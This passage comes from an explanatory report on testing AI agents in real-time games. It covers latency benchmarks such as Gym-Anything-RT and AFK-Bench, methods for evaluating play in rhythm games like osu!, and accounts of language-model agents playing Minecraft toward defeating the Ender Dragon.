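Most of the other failures were errors in vision, logic or understanding the task. Pausing the game would not correct these or the mistakes with the controls, which helps explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, still failed 30% of the tasks when the game paused. The percentages for each cause are rough because a model labeled the failures and many have several causes.

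The overall scores also combine very different results for games and web tasks. Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks on a live clock, with five attempts at each. They succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but in only 7.3% of attempts at the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra. The game scores are more useful for judging game play, because the web tasks make up most of the total and seem to reward fast reading of detailed instructions.

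### Gym-Anything-RT: the same game with and without time pressure

An agent that fails a fast game may have been too slow, or it may not have understood the game. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) separates these explanations with 100 real-time minigames, each paired with a counterpart that has the same goal and controls but doesn't require real-time reactions. In Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, for example, the agent enters a code by clicking moving keys, which may move away before the click arrives.

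For each game, one copy of GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and a solver that used hidden game data to prove that the game could be won. Another copy, which could not edit the program, checked for faults and for shortcuts such as a brake that stopped the moving parts. Each game has five difficulty levels and two sets of controls, which makes 2,000 configurations when the counterparts are included. Astra also took the test, and it is hard to know whether games written by a model favor that model.

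At the highest difficulty and on a live clock, Astra solved 9% of the real-time games and 66% of their counterparts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5% and 57%, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna solved 1% and 17%. Two open-weight Qwen models solved almost nothing in either set, so speed was not their main problem.

Slowing the real-time games raised Astra's score steadily:

| Game speed | Astra's success rate |
|---|---|
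| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused | 75% |

At normal speed, Astra scored 8% at low reasoning effort and 9% at the highest effort. When the games paused while it thought, it scored 58% and 75% on the same tasks. This is strong evidence that speed was Astra's main problem, and that extra reasoning was useful only when there was time for it.

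Astra did better on the paused games than on the counterparts. The counterparts were meant to remove the time pressure, but they still ran on a live clock, and 82% of them required the agent to follow changes over time. Pausing also helped on those counterparts, raising Luna's success from 20.4% to 31.4%.

Astra still failed a quarter of the real-time games when they were paused while it was thinking. Aggarwal and Welleck investigated the remaining difficulties mostly with Luna, so their explanations may not fully apply to Astra. Across all difficulty levels, Luna solved 29.8% of the paused real-time games, or 33.2% with simpler controls. Its paused score was 55.6% on tasks that required one of four abilities (understanding 3D scenes, following change over time, planning, and learning an unfamiliar interface) and 23.2% on tasks that required all four. In a separate live test, Luna scored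 11.3% when it had to discover the controls and rules itself and 16.2% when it was given a written explanation of them.

The games are also hard for people. One of the researchers, who had not seen them before, solved 9 of 20, in an average of 2.2 minutes each. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt and cost $4.50. One person's results are only a rough guide to human ability, but they show that many of the games can be played quickly.

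### Whole games: VideoGameBench and Portal

Results for whole games were much lower in 2025. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) asked models to finish ten games from the 1990s, three of which they kept secret. The models received only the screen, a description of the controls and the objective. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing an average of 0.48% of each game. In VideoGameBench Lite, which used fewer games and paused them while the model was thinking, the best score was 1.6%.

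The rise from 0.48% to 1.6% does not necessarily mean that pausing helped, because the live score is an average over ten games and the paused score covers only three of them. A model that completed 4.8% of one of those three games and nothing else would score 0.48% on the full set and 1.6% on the smaller one. The low paused score does show that latency was not the only obstacle for the models of early 2025.

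In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played Portal, also with the game paused while it chose its inputs. The player solves Portal's puzzles by shooting linked doorways onto walls, floors and ceilings. During each pause, Astra received screenshots and the position of the player's character, then sent a sequence of inputs. A tool unpaused the game, carried out the sequence and paused it again.

According to Tom's Hardware, the complete recordings last about 24 hours, and the video with the pauses removed lasts about two. The model made 3,336 tool calls, so each call took an average of about 26 seconds of real time, including about two seconds of play. The tokens would have cost $571.18 at API prices, but the enthusiast who ran the test had a $200 subscription that covered them.

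The run shows that a general-purpose model can interpret 3D rooms, plan solutions and carry them out over a whole commercial game. It provides little evidence about reaction speed, because Astra could study a frozen picture of Portal's gun turrets and moving platforms for as long as it liked. Astra also received position data that human players don't normally use, and people have been publishing solutions since the game came out in 2007. A success rate can't be estimated from this one run. A live run from the same starting points would show how much of the achievement depended on the pause.

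### Planning several actions at once

If a model cannot respond faster, it can do more with each response, most simply by sending several actions together. Such a sequence is often called an action chunk or a macro. This keeps the character busy, but the later actions rely on an old observation. If a response takes six seconds and contains six seconds of actions, the last action happens about 12 seconds after the screenshot it was based on. Macros therefore work best when little will change, as in a menu or a puzzle where nothing moves by itself.

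A controller avoids this problem by checking the screen as it runs. In AutoPILOT, the harness that Zhao and colleagues built, the model can write a controller as a short Python program that reads screenshots and presses keys without calling the model again. In the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a controller that found its ship and the enemy bullets by color, moved away from nearby bullets and kept firing. The agent lost three times before winning, 86 seconds into the run.

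The researchers tested AutoPILOT on AFK-Bench, a set of 120 browser games. In a third of them, an agent that does nothing soon comes to harm. In another third, the world keeps moving but waiting does no direct harm. The rest are turn-based. The researchers compared AutoPILOT with the VISTA harness, which allows only one action per call. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's success rates when the game keeps running while the model thinks.

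| Harness | Games where waiting is dangerous | All games |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 16.7% | 38.3% |
| AutoPILOT without macros or controllers | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| AutoPILOT with macros only | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| AutoPILOT with controllers only | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| AutoPILOT with both | 62.5% | 68.6% |

Macros alone more than doubled the success rate in the dangerous games, and controllers raised it further. AutoPILOT lost 4.5 points overall when the clock changed from paused to live, while VISTA lost 17.8. On the GameWorld benchmark, AutoPILOT lost 2.9 points and VISTA lost 41.2.

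AutoPILOT also beat VISTA by 17 points on AFK-Bench when the games were paused, so latency does not explain its whole advantage. Both harnesses were limited to 100 model calls, and VISTA used one for every action. With three times as many calls, VISTA's live score rose from 37.5% to 55% in a smaller comparison.

AutoPILOT's advantage over VISTA in the dangerous games also depended on restarts. On the first attempt, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time and VISTA 8.3%, so an evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have found little difference. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT reached 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%.

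Code also helped in Gym-Anything-RT, where Astra's live score rose from 9% to 31% when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run programs. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the picture and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. As in Tetris, writing a program that plays is a different skill from choosing each move, so a report should give scores both with and without code. AutoPILOT's controllers take about 0.4 seconds per step, which may still be too slow for the timing windows in a music game.

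### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Another approach is to let a fast model play while a slower one plans. Wen and colleagues tested this with AgileThinker, which runs two DeepSeek models side by side. The planner reasons without interruption. Near the end of each game step, the fast model reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses an action.

The experiments used three games, measured time in tokens, and scored play from 0 to 1. With 32,000 tokens per game step, the planner alone scored 0.92 and AgileThinker scored 0.90. With 4,000, the planner's score fell to 0.05 and AgileThinker's to 0.58. The fast model alone met every deadline, but as the games became harder its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. AgileThinker kept its advantage when the games ran in real time, but each game step lasted six minutes, so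 this result is not evidence about fast action games.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Latent Bridge*, tried the idea at a much faster pace, in seven Atari games and a driving simulator. Their slow model takes about 1.5 seconds per response. Their fast model chooses an action 15 times a second and uses each piece of advice for about 15 actions. They compared two ways of passing on the advice. A text bridge adds the slow model's written output to the fast model's prompt. A latent bridge instead uses a small trained network to convert the slow model's internal numerical state into eight vectors that the fast model can process like words.

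In Ms. Pac-Man, the fast model scored 273 alone, 401 with the text bridge and 628 with the latent bridge. In Road Runner, the corresponding scores were 0, 475 and 608. In the other five Atari games, the differences between the two bridges were not statistically significant. Using both bridges at once worsened results and cut the Road Runner score by 96%.

Advice sometimes lowered the score. In River Raid, the fast model scored 994 alone, 639 with written advice, and 566 with the latent bridge. In general, the latent bridge helped where written advice already helped. In the driving simulator, replacing the bridge's vectors with zeros or random numbers made no difference to the score.

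The experiment is a promising test of communication between models, but it does not yet demonstrate fast general play. Li and Shi trained the fast model's action-selecting part to imitate expert programs for each game. The score of zero in Road Runner came from one version of that part; with a sturdier version, all three arrangements scored about the same. Each episode lasted at most 500 actions, or about 33 seconds of play, and the reported scores came from a version that they had not optimized for speed. An evaluator testing such a pair should run the fast model alone as a baseline and measure the delay with both models running, since they may compete for the same hardware.

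## Testing play in rhythm games

In a rhythm game, the notes the player must hit come from a chart. *STRUM* (2026), which describes a program that writes charts from recordings, defines a chart as a timed sequence of notes that maps musical events to controller inputs. In games such as Rock Band and Clone Hero, people write the charts by hand, and a full set for one song takes a skilled author many hours. The chart doesn't change between plays, so a player can learn it in advance.

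This section's worked example is osu!, a free, open-source game in which the player moves the cursor to circles as they appear on the screen and clicks each one in time with the song. According to PC Gamer's *Gamers with godlike reflexes are racing to break world records*, a former professional player of the shooting game Overwatch warmed up with osu! for an hour before matches.

### How osu! scores a song

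Each hit earns a grade that depends on how far it was from the note's exact time. The timing windows depend on a setting called overall difficulty (OD), which normally runs from 0 to 10. In milliseconds on either side of the note, they are:

- 300 points: 80 − 6 × OD
- 100 points: 140 − 8 × OD
- 50 points: 200 − 10 × OD

At overall difficulty 8, the best grade requires a hit within 32 milliseconds, and the two lower grades require hits within 76 and 120 milliseconds. Anything outside 120 milliseconds is a miss. Accuracy is the points earned divided by the points available if every note had earned 300. For example, a player with 70 hits worth 300, 20 hits worth 100 and 10 misses earns 23,000 of 30,000 points, an accuracy of 76.7%.

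The game also counts combo, the number of notes hit in a row without a miss. At the same 76.7% accuracy, the longest combo could be 90 if all the misses came at the end, or only 9 if they were evenly spread. Accuracy and longest combo are both worth reporting, because losing the place in a song is a different failure from dropping a note every few seconds.

An agent can also have low accuracy even when its timing is consistent. If it presses exactly 60 milliseconds late on every note, each hit earns 100 points and its accuracy is 33.3%. Moving every press 60 milliseconds earlier would raise its accuracy to 100%. The delay may come from the harness, so an evaluator should record the time of every press and report the average timing error separately from the spread around it.

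Lin (2026), in *ChartGenEval*, shows why the gaps between notes cannot reveal such a delay. If every time t moves by the same amount δ, the gaps stay the same:

(t₂ + δ) − (t₁ + δ) = t₂ − t₁

Lin moved whole charts for Taiko-style drumming games by 15, 30 or 60 milliseconds. Measures based only on the chart barely changed, but a comparison with the song's beat recovered the shift to within 3 milliseconds in at least 169 of 170 charts. Lin was testing ways to judge generated charts, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent's presses. Lin also warns that matching each note to the nearest point on the beat can hide a shift, because a late note may be closer to the next point.

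An evaluator also needs a baseline for blind tapping. For example, a song might have 180 beats a minute and one note per beat, with the harness handling the aiming. A program that taps at the right tempo but starts at a random moment will, on average, get the best grade on about 19% of the notes, because the window for that grade covers 64 of the 333 milliseconds in each beat. The lower grades bring its average accuracy to about 32%, so a language-model agent that scores 32% on such a song may not have followed the notes at all.

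### Reacting, scheduling and scripting

A language-model agent can play by reacting to notes as they appear, scheduling its presses ahead of time, or writing a script from the chart file.

Reacting to notes as they appear tests perception and speed, and current models are usually too slow to do it. At 180 beats a minute, four or five beats pass during a 1.5-second response. On a hard osu! chart, a circle may appear only 600 milliseconds before the player has to hit it, so a model that takes 1.5 seconds to respond would miss it.

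Scheduling tests whether the agent can read upcoming notes, or find the beat by listening, and work out when each press is due. Latency matters less if the agent plans far enough ahead, at least five beats in this example. *ReaLJam* (2025) uses this approach to let a music model, which is not a language-model agent, play chords along with a person. The model first listens for a set number of beats, then predicts several beats ahead. It can't change the chords about to play, but it keeps revising later ones.

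Scheduling works only if the harness can time presses precisely. In the live mode of Gym-Anything-RT, the set of minigames described earlier, a model can send a list of presses with waits between them, but it can't set a clock time for a press. It could get every gap right and still start the sequence late. Aggarwal and Welleck measured the time from sending an action to receiving the next screenshot. Depending on the game, the median was 39 to 47 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% of cases took more than 52 to 71 milliseconds. Part of that time comes after the press, but delays can still be similar in size to osu!'s 32-millisecond window, even in a harness built for speed.

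Scripting tests whether the model can understand a file format and write working code. Anyone with an account can download osu! charts with their music, so an agent with web access could find the chart and write a program that presses at the listed times. The program could score close to 100% without processing any video or audio. If the script reads the screen instead, the program, rather than the model, reacts to the notes. It also has to be faster than AutoPILOT's controllers, which would fall behind at one note per beat in this example.

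*Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) offers a useful way to compare reacting with scheduling, using a card game in which players decide when to play their lowest card. Because language models can't directly perceive time passing, the researchers update the game state in simulated steps of 1, 0.5 or 0.25 seconds and ask the model at each step whether to wait or play. In another version, the model states in advance how long it will wait.

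The same comparison would work in a rhythm game, but with much shorter steps. They would have to be at most 64 milliseconds apart to guarantee that at least one falls within 32 milliseconds of each note. A three-minute song would then take about 2,800 model calls, so a short excerpt is more practical.

### Telling the methods apart

An evaluator can find out how an agent is playing by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what to expect in a simple one-button game.

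| Change | Reacts to the screen | Schedules from the screen | Schedules from the sound | Runs a script from the chart file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a new chart and hide the file | No change | No change | No change | Fails |
| Delay only the audio by 150 ms | No change | No change | Presses 150 ms late | No change |
| Show each note for less time | Gets worse | Gets worse | No change | No change |
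| Change the tempo mid-song | Recovers quickly | Misses until it plans again | Misses until it plans again | Misses from then on |

The audio delay should be long enough to turn a perfectly timed press into a miss, but shorter than half a beat so that, with one note per beat, the evaluator won't mistake a late press for an early one on the next note. A delay of 150 milliseconds meets both conditions at overall difficulty 8 and 180 beats a minute. A script that takes note times from the chart file and starts its timer when the music begins would also be late, so it is best to hide that file as well before concluding that an agent is listening.

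Changing the tempo can expose memorized timings. If the song and its notes run 10% faster, a script that uses the original times will fall more than 120 milliseconds behind within two seconds. An agent that notices the change could rescale the script, so a change in the middle of the song is more informative than one at the start.

A new chart is also the best protection against contamination, since people share charts and recordings of their play online. Aggarwal and Welleck apply a similar principle when they define real-time tasks. They exclude any task in which the agent could act well using only the clock and its own past actions, without looking at recent events, so their auditing agents looked for repeating motion that would allow a precomputed solution. A fixed chart that the agent already knows would fail this test, though a random chart whose notes appear at short notice could qualify.

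Hearing needs a separate test because the music does not determine the chart. Lin points out that many note sequences can suit the same song and difficulty. An agent could understand a song perfectly and still not know which notes the chart's author chose. Asking the agent to tap along to the beat with a blank screen avoids this problem.

### Direct tests are missing

There appear to be no published scores for language-model agents in osu!, StepMania, Taiko or Guitar Hero-style games. Claims about how well these agents play rhythm games are therefore inferences from other tasks.

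Gym-Anything-RT comes closest to testing play in rhythm games. Two of its 100 minigames, Polyrhythm Customs and Clockbeat Catacomb, have names that suggest rhythm, and its reviewing agents labeled both as requiring planning and reasoning about time. The main results combine all 100 games, so GPT-6 Astra's success rate doesn't measure how well it plays rhythm games. The agents playing the games received only screenshots, so they could not have used the music in any of them.

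Astra's success in Clockwork Clutch Safe is more informative. In this game, the player has to release clutches at the right moment to line up turning gears. When the researchers allowed code, Astra wrote a script that tracked a marker on each gear, estimated its speed from recent screenshots, and released the clutch when it predicted that the marker would reach the target. This is the same skill as timing a press to an approaching note. A similar script failed in Gyroscopic Tilt Board, where it had to steer a ball along a path. Each result comes from a single attempt, so together they show that a model can write such a program but not how often it would work.

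Writing a complete game-playing program is still difficult for many models. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested 13 models on 16 games. For each game, it multiplied a score for reading the game state by a score for strategy. The average across all models was 0.155, roughly what a program would get by scoring 0.4 on both parts. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 but not the strongest ones of late 2026. The average does not measure musical timing specifically, and following a chart requires much less strategy than most games do.

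### Indirect evidence: hearing music and reading it

An agent that schedules its inputs from the sound must first hear the rhythm correctly. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) tested this with 20 eight-second drum clips. The models had to count the kick and snare drum hits that fell between the beats and choose one of five scores, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. They received either the recording or the same notes as MIDI data, which lists what was played and when.

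Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 20% and 65% when given the recordings, depending on the prompt, and between 80% and 100% when given the notes. Providing two worked examples raised its score on the recordings from 25% to about 65%, but examples did not reliably help across all the models and tasks. Qwen2.5-Omni, a much smaller model, scored no more than 40% with either input, so trouble processing audio was not the only reason for its low scores.

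In one version, the model wrote the rhythm out as a grid and a separate program did the counting. The grid records when each drum sounds, which is close to what an agent needs for scheduling. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20% from the recordings without examples, no better than guessing, and 55% with examples. From the notes, it scored 80% without examples and 95% with them. The test used only 20 clips, so each answer changes the score by five percentage points. The models are from 2025.

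Newer models do better, but most still have trouble with sound. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) has 250 multiple-choice questions about short piano passages from teaching videos. The questions cover notes, chords, accompaniment and style as well as rhythm, so the results are only indirect evidence about timing. Guessing would give 25%, but the models scored much higher without any music, because the questions and answer choices contained clues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

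| Model | No music | Notes as text | Piano recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8 | 93.2 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 89.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 88.8 | 64.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8 | 86.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 57.2 | 63.2 |

Compared with no music, recordings raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 16.8 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by only 2. Written notes raised both scores by more than 25 points. Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus, however, did better with recordings than with written notes.

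The written notes give start times in steps of 10 milliseconds, which is precise enough for osu!'s best grade at overall difficulty 8. This suggests that a strong model would understand a written chart well, although choosing an answer about a passage doesn't show that it could time its presses correctly. Astra made only 17 mistakes. Five came from faulty transcriptions or a wrong answer key, and the rest tended to involve larger patterns across many notes, such as a waltz-like accompaniment in triple time.

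Reasoning helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.4% from written notes without reasoning and 88.0% at its highest reasoning setting. An agent can reason that much before a song starts, but would rarely have time to do so between notes.

### Indirect evidence: programming a piano performance

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to scripting. In its simulation, one to five robot hands play a piano. A language model receives the musical score of a piece, with the timing of each note, and writes a Python program that sets all the hand movements in advance. After each performance, the model receives its performance score and timing errors and can revise the program. It gets ten attempts, and the researchers keep the best one.

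They measure the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of pressed keys that were correct) and recall (the share of required keys that the hands pressed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score would be a useful addition to osu!'s accuracy, which does not penalize stray presses. An agent that hits all 100 notes in a song but also makes 300 unnecessary presses has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

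Xu and colleagues plot F1 scores without giving exact values. They report that the language models were competitive with two standard reinforcement-learning methods and outperformed them on Chopin's fast "Winter Wind" study with five hands. The models sometimes improved quickly within the ten attempts, but their results varied more from one attempt to the next. GPT-6 Astra tended to earn more reward as it went on, while the other models improved little or inconsistently. Both the language models and the reinforcement-learning methods struggled with the harder pieces.

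These results probably understate how well the models would script a rhythm game, where pressing a button takes one command. In OmniPiano, a program can time every note correctly and still fail because a finger doesn't reach its key. However, keeping the best of ten attempts makes the result look better than a first attempt would.

The piano tests also show why a report should describe the difficulty of its songs. In the reinforcement-learning results, F1 was 0.88 on a piece with 1.8 notes per second and 0.28 on "Winter Wind", which has 16.6. But a piece with about 9 notes per second scored 0.26, while one with about 11 scored 0.59. Notes per second is therefore worth reporting, but it does not fully capture how hard a piece is.

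### Programs built for one rhythm game

Specialist programs can already play rhythm games well. *Robo-Saber* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which people swing two sabers to cut colored blocks in time with music. Players must cut each block with the correct hand and in the correct direction while avoiding bombs and obstacles. The paper reports expert-level play, including on charts the program had not seen before.

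Kim and colleagues trained Robo-Saber, which is not a language model, on a large collection of recorded human play. At each step, it receives the position, color and direction of the upcoming blocks and the number of seconds until each one arrives. It generates several possible movements for the head and hands, simulates how each would score, and picks the best. A separate controller then moves a simulated body to follow the chosen movement.

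The game data gave the program the exact position and arrival time of each block. Its success therefore shows that a program with this information can handle the timing and movement, but not that it could find the blocks in a picture or hear the beat. A fair comparison would give a language-model agent the same data and let it schedule its movements.

Kim and colleagues also varied how many seconds ahead Robo-Saber could see, to imitate players with different planning abilities. An evaluator could do the same with a language model by first showing it several seconds of upcoming notes, then gradually showing it fewer. If the score drops sharply once the notes cover less time than the model takes to respond, latency is the likely cause. If the score is low even with several seconds of notes, the model probably has trouble reading them or timing its presses.

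## Testing play in sandbox worlds

Minecraft, the best-known sandbox world, gives the player almost no tasks, so a test there measures whether the agent can choose sensible goals and keep working toward them for hours or days.

### From bare hands to the Ender Dragon

A Minecraft world consists of one-meter blocks of earth, wood, stone and ore. Players can break nearly all of them and place them somewhere else. A new player starts with no items in a randomly generated landscape. Punching a tree yields wood for a first pickaxe, and each better pickaxe can mine harder materials. A full day lasts 20 minutes, and monsters appear at night. One of them, the creeper, walks up to the player and explodes. Players who die return to the last bed they slept in, or to the original starting point if the bed is gone. They drop everything they were carrying, and the items vanish after a few minutes.

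Minecraft players have no required goal, and *MCU* (2023) sorts its small tasks into 11 major categories. But defeating the Ender Dragon is an ending of sorts, and most of the steps toward it depend on earlier ones. The table lists these steps and when a team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents first reached each one in a run that Faldor and colleagues published in October 2026.

| Step | What it is for | Time (hours:minutes) |
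|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | Mining iron ore | 0:06 |
| Iron tools | Mining harder materials, such as diamond | 0:14 |
| Bucket | Carrying the water and lava that make obsidian, a very hard rock | 0:14 |
| Flint and steel | Lighting a portal | 1:04 |
| Nether portal | Traveling to the Nether, a dimension full of lava | 1:42 |
| Nether fortress | Finding blazes, the fiery monsters that guard it | 2:57 |
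| Ender pearls | One ingredient of an Eye of Ender, dropped by tall monsters called Endermen | 3:06 |
| Blaze rods | The other ingredient, once ground to powder | 4:17 |
| Eyes of Ender | Finding the stronghold and opening the portal inside it | 10:43 |
| Stronghold | Reaching the portal to the End | 13:17 |
| The End | Reaching the dragon | 13:33 |
| Ten crystals destroyed | Stopping the dragon from healing | 26:34 |
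| Dragon defeated | The goal | 27:14 |

Even the early steps are hard for a program that has to learn the game by trial and error. Scientific American reports that Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning program, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. The Gemini team, which did not have to discover that diamonds exist or where to dig for them, got diamonds in under two hours.

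### Four Gemini agents

The researchers gave the agents one paragraph of instructions about the game, which stated the goal, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide the work. They also gave general instructions to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. They supplied no strategy, route or library of skills.

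Each agent was a general-purpose coding agent that controlled one player through Mineflayer, the programming library that Orak's agent also used. The agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as walking to a place and mining all the iron nearby, then read the text it returned, without any images, and wrote the next program. Mineflayer handled basic actions and a plugin found walkable routes, but the agents had to decide what to do and in what order. Over the run, they wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error.

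The game ran in real time, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. For most of the rest, its character stood idle while the model read results, reasoned and wrote code. Monsters caused most of the 605 deaths, and the waiting may have contributed. Each player died once every 11 minutes on average.

The Nether portal was lit within the first 6% of the run, while two later stretches took up more than 70% of it.

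The first was the six and a half hours between getting blaze rods and making Eyes of Ender. The team had both ingredients early but kept losing the blaze powder on the way home. One player, janesick, burned to death carrying twelve portions of it, and a fireball from a flying monster called a Ghast destroyed another pile of dropped items. After the fireball, another player, auratian, posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix.

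The second was the 13 hours the team spent in the End before destroying the last crystal. The dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, they read its internal state from the game and wrote rules, such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching only while the dragon was perched. But the dragon's health kept returning to full, and auratian didn't point out that the ten crystals were healing it until about 21 hours into the run. Auratian also worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt beside each pillar and punching the crystal at the top. The team then destroyed all ten in four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

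This delay suggests that an agent can fail to use information from its training when it needs it. Guides to the fight routinely tell players to destroy the crystals first, so the model's training data almost certainly included this advice, but the agents took more than seven hours in the End to act on it.

At other times the agents used such knowledge very well. Endermen are almost three blocks tall and teleport toward a player who looks at them, so three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and attacked the Endermen from inside. Five and a half hours into the run, they had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

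They found the stronghold with geometry. An Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. Janesick threw one from each of two places, recorded the flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed:

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the throw positions on the map, u₁ and u₂ are the directions the eyes flew, and t₁ and t₂ are the distances from the throws to the crossing point. The first throw was from (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from there, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), so the estimate was off by only 43 blocks. Human players use the same method, usually with less precise measurements.

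### How the team divided the work

Ten minutes into the run, janesick proposed a set of roles in the chat, and auratian replied with a different plan within a minute. The group soon settled into roles. Bulicame mined diamonds while janesick turned iron ore into tools. Auratian got the portal ready, and gyldenia collected food, beds and other supplies. The roles changed later as the work changed, and gyldenia destroyed six of the ten crystals.

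The agents exchanged only 229 messages before the win, about two per player per hour. They kept shared notes on where chests, portals and dangers were, so they did not have to ask each other.

The team's best recovery came on the way to the stronghold. Auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Janesick and auratian each sent bulicame, who was eight meters away, the eyes' exact location and the minute they would disappear. Bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. Otherwise, the team would have had to collect the ingredients again, and getting the blaze powder had already taken most of a night.

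The four players used about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens before they won. At list prices, these tokens cost about $520 at the model's introductory rate, or $1,040 at the standard rate. People take a median of 45 hours to finish the game's main story, but the record for a random world is under seven minutes, so neither time is a good benchmark for a team of four that plays by writing code.

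Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Mineflayer provides the exact positions of blocks and creatures, including ore behind solid rock. It also provides the dragon's internal state, which human players can't see. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill. The server restarted six times, pausing the game for a total of about 20 minutes. The agents also had web search, but it is unlikely that they looked up a guide, since none of their in-game programs or messages mentioned a web source.

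The reported result comes from a single run, which was the first one launched. Reporting the first run is better than picking the best of many attempts, but one run can't show how often the team would win.

### One agent with ordinary controls

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a much longer test in which GPT-6 Astra played Minecraft through ordinary computer controls. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reported in September 2026 that Astra got further than any other AI system in the 141-hour test. Astra had stored valuable late-game items in a chest, but a creeper exploded and destroyed both the chest and Astra's bed, so the agent lost its equipment and the place where it would reappear after dying.

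Astra discovered the loss some time later and spent several hours doing nothing but farming potatoes. It never defeated the dragon.

After the explosion, Astra had no equipment and needed food, so a potato farm was a reasonable place to start. But farming for several hours suggests that it had lost track of the larger goal or judged it out of reach, and only its reasoning and notes could show which. The article's joke about a very human lapse in motivation is a poor explanation. The explosion hadn't reset everything, because the world and whatever Astra had learned about it remained. The Gemini team went from nothing to iron tools in 14 minutes, although it had four players and a much easier interface.

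The interface is the most likely reason for the gap between the two runs. A Mineflayer program can read the position of every creature nearby, so it can detect a creeper coming from behind. An agent that works from the screen has to be looking in the right direction, recognize the creeper, and move the character away in time. Routine tasks are also harder from the screen. Mining every iron ore within 16 blocks takes one short program in Mineflayer, but with a mouse and keyboard it takes hundreds of small movements, any of which can go wrong.

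Team size could also matter. When auratian drowned, a teammate was close enough to save the eyes. A lone agent would have had to return from its bed before the items disappeared. Several players can also keep supplies in several places and work on different steps at once. Total playing time can't explain the gap, because four players for 27 hours is about 109 player-hours, fewer than Astra's 141.

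The effect of the difficulty setting is harder to judge. If Astra played on a harder setting than Easy, it would have taken more damage in every fight and had to spend more time on food. But this does not explain the decisive loss, because a creeper can also blow up a chest on Easy.

Faldor and colleagues mention two amateur projects that defeated the dragon. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level Minecraft tools, on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planning model with a model that selected actions, in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty, where almost no monsters attack. The Claude run shows that an agent can win without teammates or the Easy setting. Both projects gave the models more help with the game than the Gemini team had, which again points to the interface as an explanation. The Claude win came on September 15, the day before the Tom's Hardware article, so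 the claim that Astra had gone further than any other AI is not true of Minecraft in general.

Still, the evidence is weak. The runs used different models with different instructions, and people are more likely to publish a dragon kill than a failure. If the Gemini and Astra set-ups each had a 50% chance of winning, a single run of each would produce one win and one loss half the time by chance alone. The Vals AI test might also have ended differently if a creeper had wandered the other way.

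To settle this, an evaluator would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by giving Astra the Mineflayer interface or having a lone Gemini agent play on Easy. Two interfaces, two team sizes and two difficulties make eight combinations. Five runs of each would cost about $21,000 if every run cost $520, as the Gemini run did. It would be much cheaper to stop each run at the Nether portal, which the Gemini team reached in under two hours, and test the later stages from saved worlds.

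### Alem: separating teamwork from skill

The Gemini run can't show how much the agents gained from working together, because nobody ran one of them alone. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) measures teamwork more directly. Its benchmark, Alem, is a grid world in the tradition of Crafter. Three agents with different specialties explore nine levels, where they gather materials, trade, craft, build and fight.

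Some tasks in Alem need more than one agent. In a synchronous task, two or all three agents must act on the same target in the same step, for instance by striking the same rock. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. Alem resamples these requirements for every episode, so agents cannot succeed by repeating a memorized pattern.

A single number, α, sets the difficulty. It affects how many agents a task is likely to need, how long a handover can take, and how well agents do tasks outside their specialty. A specialist always succeeds at its own kind of task, and any other agent succeeds with probability 1 − α. That probability is 70% on Easy (α = 0.3) and 10% on Hard (α = 0.9).

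Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team with copies of itself, and scored ordinary progress and coordination separately. The table shows some of the results on Hard, as percentages of the maximum reward in each category.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
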